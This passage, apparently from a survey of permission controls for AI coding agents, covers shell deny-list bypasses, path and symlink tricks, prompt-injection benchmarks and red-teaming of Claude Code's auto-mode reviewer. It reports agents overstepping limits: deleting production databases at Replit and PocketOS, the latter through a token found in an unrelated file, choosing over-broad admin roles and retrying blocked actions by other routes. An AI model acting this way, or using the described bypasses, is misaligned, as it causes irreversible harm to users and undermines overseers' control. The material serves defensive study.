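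Less popular commands were more likely to get past the lists, which suggests the lists' writers hadn't thought of them. Commands with several uses got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands with one use. Chen and Lin think people leave versatile commands off on purpose because they need them for ordinary work. If so, adding the missing commands to the lists isn't a realistic fix.

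They reject a third explanation, that the missed commands have undocumented abilities. Among commands whose short help page mentioned an operation, 40.1% were working bypasses, compared with 5.7% of the others. This comparison is weak evidence, because a command whose help page mentions reading files is more likely to be able to read files.

### One command, unexpected effects

A rule can also match exactly the command its writer had in mind and still permit too much. Before version 1.0.4, Claude Code didn't ask for permission to run a command whose name looked harmless but which could send data over the network. NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

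Such gaps arise because several programs interpret the same text. The harness parses the command to make its decision, and the shell parses it again to run it. Each program that the shell starts then interprets its own arguments. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested how far these readings differ in eight coding agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI but not Claude Code. For each test command, Li recorded the decision of the agent's own checker, and also ran the command in an isolated container to record which programs it started and which files it changed.

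The most widespread problem arose with commands that the checkers parsed correctly. In 55 test cases, a program normally used to inspect files wrote to a file or launched another program because of its arguments or settings. Every checker allowed some of these, from 9 for the strictest to 47 for the most permissive. Two agents also shared a parser with a defect that could hide a second command from the check.

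Codex also ran a command without the user's chosen read-only sandbox if every part of the command matched an allow rule. On its own, the sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases. Once Li added allow rules for the usual inspection programs, 39 of the 55 qualified to run outside it. A user who added those rules to avoid needless prompts would have unintentionally turned off the stronger protection for those commands.

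### A path and the file it leads to

The settings above also include a `Read` rule that denies access to the salary list. It applies to Claude Code's file-reading tool and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, such as `cat` and `head`. It also applies when a command redirects its input from the file.

Like other harness rules, a rule that matches command text misses a script that opens a protected file itself. The path is written in the script instead of the command, or the script may build the path as it runs, after the harness has allowed the command. Reading the script beforehand wouldn't always help, because the files a program opens can depend on its input.

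Even when the harness does receive a path, the path is only a string, and the file it leads to can change. In an example from UT Austin's slides, `exports/latest` looks like part of a project but is a symbolic link to a payroll folder elsewhere on the machine. A check that compares only the text would accept it. The slides recommend finding the real location first, then comparing that with the permitted folder.

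Claude Code checks both the path the model requested and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. When a file tool opens the file, Claude Code checks that the path still leads to the location it approved. This guards against the kind of race Garfinkel found in Janus, where a link changed between the check and the action. Claude Code can do this for its own tools, but not for a file that a script opens later.

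The path in a rule can be misleading too. In Claude Code, a path from the root of the file system must start with two slashes, as in the settings above. A path with one slash starts from a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. A user who puts `Read(/secrets/**)` in their personal settings blocks a folder inside Claude Code's configuration directory, but the `secrets` folder in their project stays readable.

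Links can cause the same confusion. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, and before version 2.1.268 a rule that denied `/etc` didn't cover paths written with `/private/etc`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user reports of similar failures, including a shell rule that blocked relative paths but not the equivalent absolute ones.

### The rules people write

Many users have rules that allow far more than a narrow pattern would. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a shell allow rule by June 2026. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)`. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially the same as allowing everything.

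It isn't clear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed any shell command. If they are shares of rule writers, about a quarter of active users had. Either way the share is large, and Anthropic says it was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

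People presumably write broad interpreter rules because a coding agent runs many short scripts, and a narrow pattern that matches one would rarely match the next. In auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, Claude Code suspends these rules so that commands can't skip the review. It doesn't change the settings file, and the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

Harnesses also generate rules for their users. When someone approves a command and asks not to be prompted again, the harness saves a rule containing some or all of the command's words. After a prompt for `npm test`, Claude Code offers to save `npm test *`. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, found that OpenCode looks up how many words to keep in a dictionary of about 130 entries, which a language model generated. For git, it keeps two words, so approving a `git commit` command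 allows later commits but not every git command.

A broad allow rule can undercut a deny list. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a guide to configuring Claude Code with a settings file meant to block all web access. The file allows every shell command and denies the web tools and a few download programs by name. A Python script could still make a web request without matching any of those names. The file also turns on the sandbox, the only setting in it that could restrict such a script.

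Some rules that developers want can't be written as patterns. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, which contain developers' written instructions to Claude Code, and checked which of their security rules a built-in control could enforce without extra code. Only about 4% of the rules had a control that covered the whole rule, which is the figure Yan prefers. Under a looser standard, about 16% had a match.

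A deny rule can enforce "never run `npm publish`", the command that releases a package to the public, but not "publish only when making a release", because the command is the same whether or not a release is intended. Similarly, whether a commit breaks a ban on committing passwords depends on what the files contain, which a pattern for `git commit` doesn't check. Yan's search missed about a third of the security rules in the files, so the percentages apply only to the rules it found.

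### Deny lists, allow lists and accidents

The evidence favours allow lists for deciding what may run without a prompt. There are practically unlimited ways to delete a file, but an agent needs far fewer commands for routine work. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing by default also applies, because users notice a gap in an allow list when it interrupts them.

But an allow list of program names isn't enough, as Li's 55 cases showed. Li's alternative, ShellPlan, parses a command once, checks its arguments against a list of permitted forms, and runs the approved plan itself instead of passing the text to a shell. It let through none of 4,174 attack cases. An earlier prototype without argument checks let through 32 of the 55, so the protection depends mostly on describing what each program's arguments do. Li wrote these descriptions for 20 common programs.

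This strictness reduces the number of legitimate tasks that agents complete. Across ten models, they completed 74 of 100 under ShellPlan, compared with 93 without any check. Most of the drop came from smaller models, and the six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks. The guarantee about which files a command can change does not cover programs such as `npm` and `make`, which run a project's own code. Running that code is a large part of a coding agent's job, so even a careful allow list has to leave some of the protection to a sandbox.

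Deny lists can be defended more modestly as "guardrails against accidents", the term used in UT Austin's slides. The instructor's own settings allow every shell command and deny about 20 patterns for well-known disasters, such as erasing a disk. The instructor relies on other habits to limit the damage, including backing up all important work to a remote repository and reviewing changes. Students are told not to start with these settings. Similarly, in May 2026 Claude Code still asked before deleting the user's home directory, even in the mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic called this "a circuit breaker against model error".

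The defence is reasonable, because a model that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to evade a rule and will probably write the command in its usual form. This fits the coding sessions that Zheng and colleagues replayed, where checks on tool calls did well against undisguised violations. An ask rule on `git push` is therefore useful, since it will probably stop the agent at a point where the user may want to check its work.

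Deny lists are less reliable against an overeager agent, which may respond to a refusal by looking for another command with the same effect. They are weakest against prompt injection, because an attacker can choose the command's wording. Chen and Lin assume that the attacker has read the list, which is realistic when a project publishes its settings along with its code. Li counted 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval. Of these, 113 concerned OpenClaw and 58 concerned ten other coding agents.

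For the `curl` rule, Anthropic suggests denying the common download programs and having the agent fetch pages with a separate tool, `WebFetch`. A rule such as `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` checks the hostname of the requested address, so option order and spacing no longer matter. The agent could still reach other sites through the shell, so Anthropic says the user should also set the sandbox's network allowlist if the restriction must be strictly enforced.

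## Typed tools and the resources behind them

Unlike a shell command, a call to `send_email` passes the recipient, subject, body and attachment as separate arguments. The tool's definition names each argument and gives it a type, such as text, a number or a list, so a policy can refer directly to a recipient, an amount or a customer record.

### A decision over named arguments

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, present a harness that developers can build into their own applications. They define its permission decision as a function, which in slightly simpler notation is:

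D(*t*, *a*, *s*, *P*) ∈ {allow, ask, deny}

Here *t* is the tool, *a* its arguments, *s* the state of the session and *P* the policy. The state includes facts that aren't in the call, such as whether the user has put the agent in read-only mode. Each rule in *P* has an outcome and three tests, one each for the tool's name, the arguments and the state. The rule applies only if all three tests pass.

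For the message to Alice, a rule could look like this:

```
allow send_email
  when to == ["alice@example.com"]
   and attachment == "/work/reports/summary-v3.pdf"
deny every other call to send_email
```

The rule stops a message to Bob and a message with the salary list attached, but it doesn't restrict the body. Somebody also had to look up Alice's address and find out which version the manager approved. If they got the version wrong, the rule enforces the wrong version.

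An amount works in much the same way. Suppose a shop's agent has a tool called `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount in pounds. The shop wants the agent to refund up to £50 per order on its own, and up to £500 if a member of staff agrees. The first matching line applies:

```
total = amount + earlier refunds on this order

deny   when amount <= 0
allow  when total <= 50
ask    when total <= 500
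deny   otherwise
```

If the agent has already refunded £30 on an order and proposes another £30, the total is £60 and a person has to decide. A rule based only on the amount in each call would allow both refunds, and any number of further ones like them. The earlier refunds are part of the state, and the permission check should read them from the shop's payment records, because a total kept only for the session would restart at zero in the next one.

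The type of an argument doesn't determine what it means. A number can be in pounds or pence. If the tool takes amounts in pounds but the rule's author wrote the limit in pence, a limit meant to be £50 lets the agent refund £5,000 without asking.

Designers also have to choose what happens when no rule matches. Agentao applies its fixed prohibitions first, then the restrictions for read-only mode and for the current run, then the application's own rules and finally the presets for the chosen mode. If nothing matches, it allows the call unless the tool's registration requires confirmation. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative, and it does refuse unknown tools and malformed calls. But if a developer registers a refund tool, forgets to require confirmation and writes no rule for it, the tool could run unchecked. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require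 refusing the call.

### Progent's rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every tool call that no rule allows. Each rule allows or forbids a named tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. These conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text against a pattern. Progent checks the forbidding rules first. By default, it responds to a blocked call with a message that suggests trying another tool or other arguments, but it can instead stop the agent or refer the decision to the user.

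Progent can cap a single refund, but its conditions cover only the arguments of the current call, so a fixed rule can't track the running total. To limit the total, someone would have to lower the cap after each refund.

In the tests, a language model wrote the rules for each task from the user's request and revised them as the agent worked. Progent used a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, to check whether a revision would permit any call that the old rules blocked. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect at once, and the others need approval. Only 6% of revisions needed approval.

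Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt-injection benchmarks. It cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

AgentDojo also directly tests whether checking arguments matters. One rival defence had a model choose the tools for a task in advance and removed the others, without looking at arguments. It let more attacks through than Progent and blocked more legitimate work, because it had to keep or remove each tool as a whole. An agent that must email Alice needs `send_email`, and once it has the tool, only a rule about the recipient can keep it from emailing an attacker.

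How much Progent helps depends on the model. The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a malicious tool result may lead Progent to relax its own policy during an update. The approval step prevents this only if someone refuses bad requests. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% includes some of this risk. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

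Progent can't stop attacks that need no forbidden call. If the user asks for a hotel booking, a dishonest listing can lead the agent to choose one valid hotel over another, and the call that books it complies with every rule. Progent also can't stop an agent from giving the user false information in its reply.

### Permissions on the resource

A calendar may be accessible through several tools and through a web page. A rule written for one tool doesn't cover the others, so the policy's author has to repeat it for each. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach the permission to the calendar instead. Their system reaches a decision in four steps:

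1. The calendar's developer describes its contents as a tree, with years divided into months and months into days, and lists actions such as read, write and create.
2. The user grants a permission, for example `Year(2026)::Month(June), read`.
3. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the developer translates the call and its arguments into the permissions it needs.
4. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains.

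For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to the same tree. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A hides the parts that the agent has no permission for. Parts that aren't in the file stay visible, so nobody has to map every heading and logo. However, if the calendar's designers add a panel of private notes, the agent can read it until somebody updates the file.

Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A with two demonstrations, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event on June 29. It could search for flights but could book one only after the user granted permission for that flight. The same permissions worked for an agent that called tools and for one that used a browser. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves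 and did not measure attack or completion rates. The demonstrations therefore show that AC4A can enforce a correct mapping, but not how often developers would write one.

AC4A cannot verify the developer's function. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a call that reads events from January to mid-February while the function reports only January. AC4A would let an agent with permission for January read the February events too. Their sample function for a calendar can also misreport a call, because it infers the action from words in the call's name, such as "create" or "update", and treats any name without a listed word as a read. If the developer later added a call named `delete_event`, the function would class the deletion as a read.

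Limits on amounts are awkward to express here. To allow purchases under $200, the developer has to define "checkout under 200 USD" as a separate resource, although Sharma and Grossman plan to add comparisons. Permissions also last until the user removes them, and "write" usually covers both changing and deleting. An agent given write permission to move one meeting could later delete another on the same day.

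### Hiding tools from the model

A policy about tools can also take effect earlier, when the harness tells the model which tools exist. Uppala (2026) tested this in *Prompts Don't Protect* for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Each tool has a tag, such as "payments" or "analytics", and a proxy between the agent and the servers lists only the tools whose tags match the agent's role. The proxy checks the tag again when the agent calls a tool, in case the model invents the name of a hidden tool or picks one up from injected text.

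Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one, a supposed chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. He tested the model under three conditions: with all the tools and no guidance, with all the tools and a written list of the permitted ones, and with only the tools that the proxy let through. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

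| Model | No guidance | Written list | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The high rates come from the condition without guidance, where the models had no rule to break, although the paper's abstract describes them as occurring despite explicit instructions not to use the tools. The results with the written list are a fairer measure of how well instructions work, and they differ widely between models.

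Uppala also forced the models to call a tool on every task, which probably raised the rates because they could not decline. In a separate test, the models could decline, and the permitted tools could not satisfy any of the 100 requests. Given only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases.

The zero follows from the design. A model can't choose a tool that the proxy doesn't list, and the proxy rejects calls to forbidden tools, so the result should hold for any model as long as every call goes through the proxy and the tags are right. That is an advantage over written instructions. But the zero covers only the choice of tool. The proxy doesn't check arguments, so an agent with the payments role could refund any amount to anyone. Uppala also excludes malicious tool descriptions and handovers to another agent with broader permissions.

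Hiding a tool also doesn't ensure that the model stops when it can't do the task. On the same 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B still called a permitted tool 71% of the time when the proxy hid the others. Those calls don't count as violations, but using a permitted tool for the wrong purpose can also do damage.

### When the arguments are right and the effect is wrong

A typed argument can be as broad as a shell command. Suppose the shop's agent also has a tool called `run_query`, whose only argument is an SQL database query. One query might look up an order and another might delete every order, but a rule that checks only types would accept both as text. Searching the text for forbidden words would have the same problems as matching patterns in shell commands. The developer could offer narrower tools, such as `get_order` with an order number, but the agent could then no longer run queries that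 nobody had foreseen. The developer could keep `run_query` more safely by giving it a read-only database account, so that the database refuses a deletion however the agent words it.

A tool may also do more than its description suggests, like the mail tool that read a password file. Rules about the call can't catch this, and a plausible description can mislead whoever writes the rules. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, and the model that wrote the policies had allowed these tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that people could have told the two apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. When people who had that knowledge wrote the rules, the attack success rate fell to zero.

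Even an accurate tool description can go out of date. Zhou and Zhang discuss a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same, so every existing rule still matches. One system in their survey, ETDI, has providers sign each version of a tool's definition. Signing can reveal a changed definition, but the company that runs a remote tool can change what the tool does without changing its definition.

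Openly announced changes can cause trouble too. If `send_email` gains a `bcc` argument for blind copies, the rule for Alice doesn't mention it, so the agent could copy Bob in unless the check rejects arguments that the rule leaves out.

Finally, a tool usually acts through a credential, which may permit far more than the tool does, like the mail credential that lost its limit on recipients. When it does, the tool's narrow arguments protect the user only while the agent goes through the tool.

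### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, but the agent evidently still had access that let it delete the data. Replacing that access with a read-only database account during the freeze would have enforced the restriction whether or not the agent cooperated.

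A case from 2026 shows the role of the credential more clearly. On April 24, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's hosting provider, Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, wrote that the company had created the token to add and remove custom domains and didn't know it could also delete stored data.

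Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side and largely agrees. The token had access to the whole account, the broadest level Railway offers. Narrower tokens existed, but the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it chose to do so as a step towards fixing something else.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway's tokens can be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment such as testing, but these limits don't restrict what a token can do there. A token limited to PocketOS's production environment would presumably still have permitted the deletion. To match the founder's purpose, Railway would have needed to offer a token that could change only domains.

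Railway's API had the same weakness as `run_query`. Programs send it the text of a query, and a domain change and a deletion go to the same address, so a network allowlist would have had to permit both or neither. Well-designed tools in the harness would not have helped either, because the agent contacted Railway directly.

Railway used to give people who deleted a storage volume on its website 48 hours to undo it, but when a program made the same request, the volume was deleted at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request, and it recovered PocketOS's data. The delay follows the principle behind AC4A, because the protection now applies to the stored data however the request arrives. It also limits the damage when every permission check has failed.

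Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that users don't store on disk, and concludes that an agent using it can't "go rogue". This is too optimistic because, although the fixed tools remove the free-form query, an agent with a shell can still use a broad token that somebody left in another file.

### Effect contracts and their upkeep

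Zhou and Zhang's proposed remedy for hidden effects is the effect contract. It lists the resources that a tool operation may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data and what the operation may change in other systems. A check can then compare the policy with the possible effects of a call as well as with its arguments. For the mail tool, whose employer requires it to keep a copy of each message, a contract might read:

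```
send_email(to, subject, body, attachment)
  reads:    the attached file
  sends:    subject, body and attachment
            to the addresses in "to"
            to the company's mail archive
  changes:  adds one message to the Sent folder
```

The archive isn't in the tool's arguments. If the user's policy allows only Alice to receive the summary, a check that uses this contract would find the conflict, and someone could decide whether the archive counts as a recipient. Without the contract, the check would cover only Alice's address.

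If a tool's contract lists effects that the tool can't produce, the check may block legitimate work. If it leaves out effects that the tool can produce, the check may approve a call that breaks the policy, and this mistake is harder to notice.

Writing a contract requires several kinds of evidence. Program analysis can find operations a tool might perform, records of past runs show what it did, and its developer can describe what happens inside a service that outsiders can't inspect. For closed services, Zhou and Zhang suggest running trials in a sandbox and checking outgoing data and what the service changed. A trial may still miss an effect that occurs only for certain customers or at the end of the month, so they want contracts to mark the effects that remain uncertain.

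Somebody then has to repeat part of this work whenever the tool changes. Zhou and Zhang propose comparing code, developers' specifications and observed network traffic between versions, so that people review only the differences. Reviewers must decide whether the permissions users have already granted cover the new behaviour or whether users must give approval again. This proposal remains a research direction, but AC4A gives some idea of the effort involved. Its mappings record less than a full contract would, yet Sharma and Grossman call maintaining them the system's most significant practical limitation. They built a working map of Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but Microsoft could break it by redesigning the page.

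Maintaining a contract seems most worthwhile for narrow tools that send data out, move money or delete things. An accurate contract for a broad tool such as `run_query` would have to list every table that its database account can read or change. Nearly any policy would conflict with that list, so the developer would still have to narrow the tool or its account.

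## A model that judges each action against the user's request

An effect contract can list everything `send_email` does, but not what the user asked for. A message to Bob is a mistake only because the user asked for one to Alice. Some coding agents therefore have a second language model read the user's messages and decide whether each proposed action fits them.

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic released it as a research preview in March 2026 and made it the default on most plans in August. By November, terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise.

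### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of the prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The low rate for permission requests doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. The gap is wide, though some of it may exist because a plan gives users more to disagree with.

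Many users avoid the prompts altogether. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files.

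Even people who check an agent's code carefully may not check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but the developers had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

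*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that users may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or delivery pressure. A tool therefore shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. This matters for auto mode because its reviewer has to infer consent from a conversation.

### What skips review

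In Anthropic's March description, auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review. So do actions that match the user's own narrow allow rules.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

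Anthropic's current documentation describes the same order but adds exceptions. For example, an edit to a protected file goes to the reviewer even if an allow rule matches. The user's deny rules still block actions before the reviewer receives them, and ask rules for particular commands still prompt the user.

Narrow shell allow rules stay in force in auto mode, so they can let a dangerous argument through without review if the rule's author didn't foresee it. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all shell allow rules in this mode, but each command then has to wait for review.

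In the example of the summary for Alice, the agent could read every draft in the reports folder without review, and the salary list too, unless a separate rule protected it. The reviewer would make its first decision when the agent tried to send something. Skipping review for reads is a reasonable way to save time because reading a file doesn't disclose it to anyone outside, but it makes the later decision about sending much more important.

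When an agent hands part of a task to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the agent asks for looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, as well as the subagent's actions and its final report.

### Two stages

The reviewer is instructed to err on the side of blocking, and first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same material again and is told to reason carefully. Its second answer determines whether the action runs.

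Anthropic's own tests of this design for the March release used 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which Claude had been overeager, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions the first stage flagged, so it reduces false blocks but can't catch anything the first stage missed. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

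The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30% if the 52 were a random sample. But Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. The result for leaks is more precise, with an interval of roughly 4% to 7%, but Anthropic generated those leaks for the test.

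When the reviewer blocks an action, the session continues. Claude receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. A false block therefore usually leads to only one retry, which makes a cautious reviewer less disruptive.

### What the reviewer doesn't see

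In the March design, the reviewer saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's prose so the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion.

Anthropic also removed the results of tool calls from the reviewer's input, because hostile instructions usually arrive in a file or web page that the agent reads. If a web page contains an instruction to send a password file to some address, the reviewer never reads the page, but it can still block the upload because the user didn't ask for it.

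Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

A separate filter scans tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds any. To succeed, an attack must get past the filter, influence the agent, and produce an action that the reviewer model approves without being given the hostile text.

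This hides some useful facts from the reviewer. If the user never mentioned job `abc123`, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. In the summary example, if the agent learned from a file that the manager had approved version 2, the reviewer wouldn't see that approval. And like any check on tool calls, it wouldn't detect that a mail tool also reads a password file.

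The reviewer does have an advantage over a pattern rule when the agent writes a script and then runs it. Its input also includes the earlier call that wrote the script, and Anthropic instructs it to evaluate the script's contents. If Bob's address is in the script, the reviewer can find it.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work in git, Claude Code runs its own check for that work and gives the reviewer the result. The reviewer also reads the project's `CLAUDE.md` instructions. The documentation describes these inputs for reviews that Claude Code requests itself, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the review.

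### Scope, consent and ownership

Auto mode's rules can refer to things that system calls and typed arguments don't represent, such as the scope of a request. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a git project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own machine.

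The reviewer can apply a rule that a vague request doesn't authorise an irreversible action. A pattern that matches the delete command can't do this, because it can't take the request into account.

Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent searched the cluster's jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. The reviewer might not have information about the owner either, but it can check whether the user named this job. The user hadn't, which is Anthropic's reason for blocking the action. A cluster rule that let people delete only their own jobs would protect other users' jobs more reliably, though the agent could still cancel the wrong one of the user's own jobs.

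Anthropic presents these two cases as actions that auto mode is designed to block. Auto mode did block the action in a third case, where an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The reviewer could detect the excess access by comparing the role with the request.

In another internal case, an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. It was still trying to share the report, but with a different audience. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

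These decisions follow rules written in ordinary prose. Anthropic suggests that administrators describe their trusted systems as they would to a new engineer. "Hard" denials block actions such as sending secrets outside the organisation, whatever the user says. "Soft" denials cover destructive actions the user may legitimately want, and an exception or a sufficiently specific request can override them.

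One soft denial covers force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history on a server. The user can authorise one by asking the agent to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo". Permission normally covers one action, so the next force push needs a new request unless the user has granted standing approval.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer treats these as a reason to block actions until the user lifts them. But Claude Code doesn't store them as rules, and a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

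Anthropic sets the default policy and changes it over time. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reproduced some of the rules from launch day, when auto mode blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. By November it allowed this by default. Either choice is defensible, but a user who relied on the block could lose it after an update.

### Consent read too broadly

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the command as dangerous, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission.

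For example, the user may have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project) without mentioning a force push, although that might be one way to do the job. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to correct the error by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

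People also make this kind of mistake, and it isn't obvious how literally a reviewer should read a request. A user who asks an agent to fix a failing build has implicitly approved many small steps, and a reviewer that required explicit permission for each would bring back the permission prompts that auto mode is meant to remove.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous or the reviewer lacked context. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found many more risky actions getting through than Anthropic had, partly because edits inside the project skip review.

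### The August tests

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only six that the testers refused.

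The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than someone working on their own project, but they also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out safe commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, these limitations can't plausibly explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

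The study also suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, but even early in a session they refused only about 17%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

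Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and held back a second set for another test. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, and the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out set is the better measure, because Anthropic couldn't tune the reviewer to it. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original's miss rate there was also 12%, the new one would be about 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks.

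Anthropic achieved this mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a project's repository was public, because an upload that is routine for a private repository can be a leak for a public one. But Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) points out that more information also increases cost and the risk of prompt injection. The paper lists what counts as a user's authorisation among the questions that developers of such reviewers have yet to answer.

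A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but without auto mode or any other permission check, attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Because the models resisted nearly all attacks on their own, the test provides little evidence of how much protection the reviewer adds.

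### The same command with different effects

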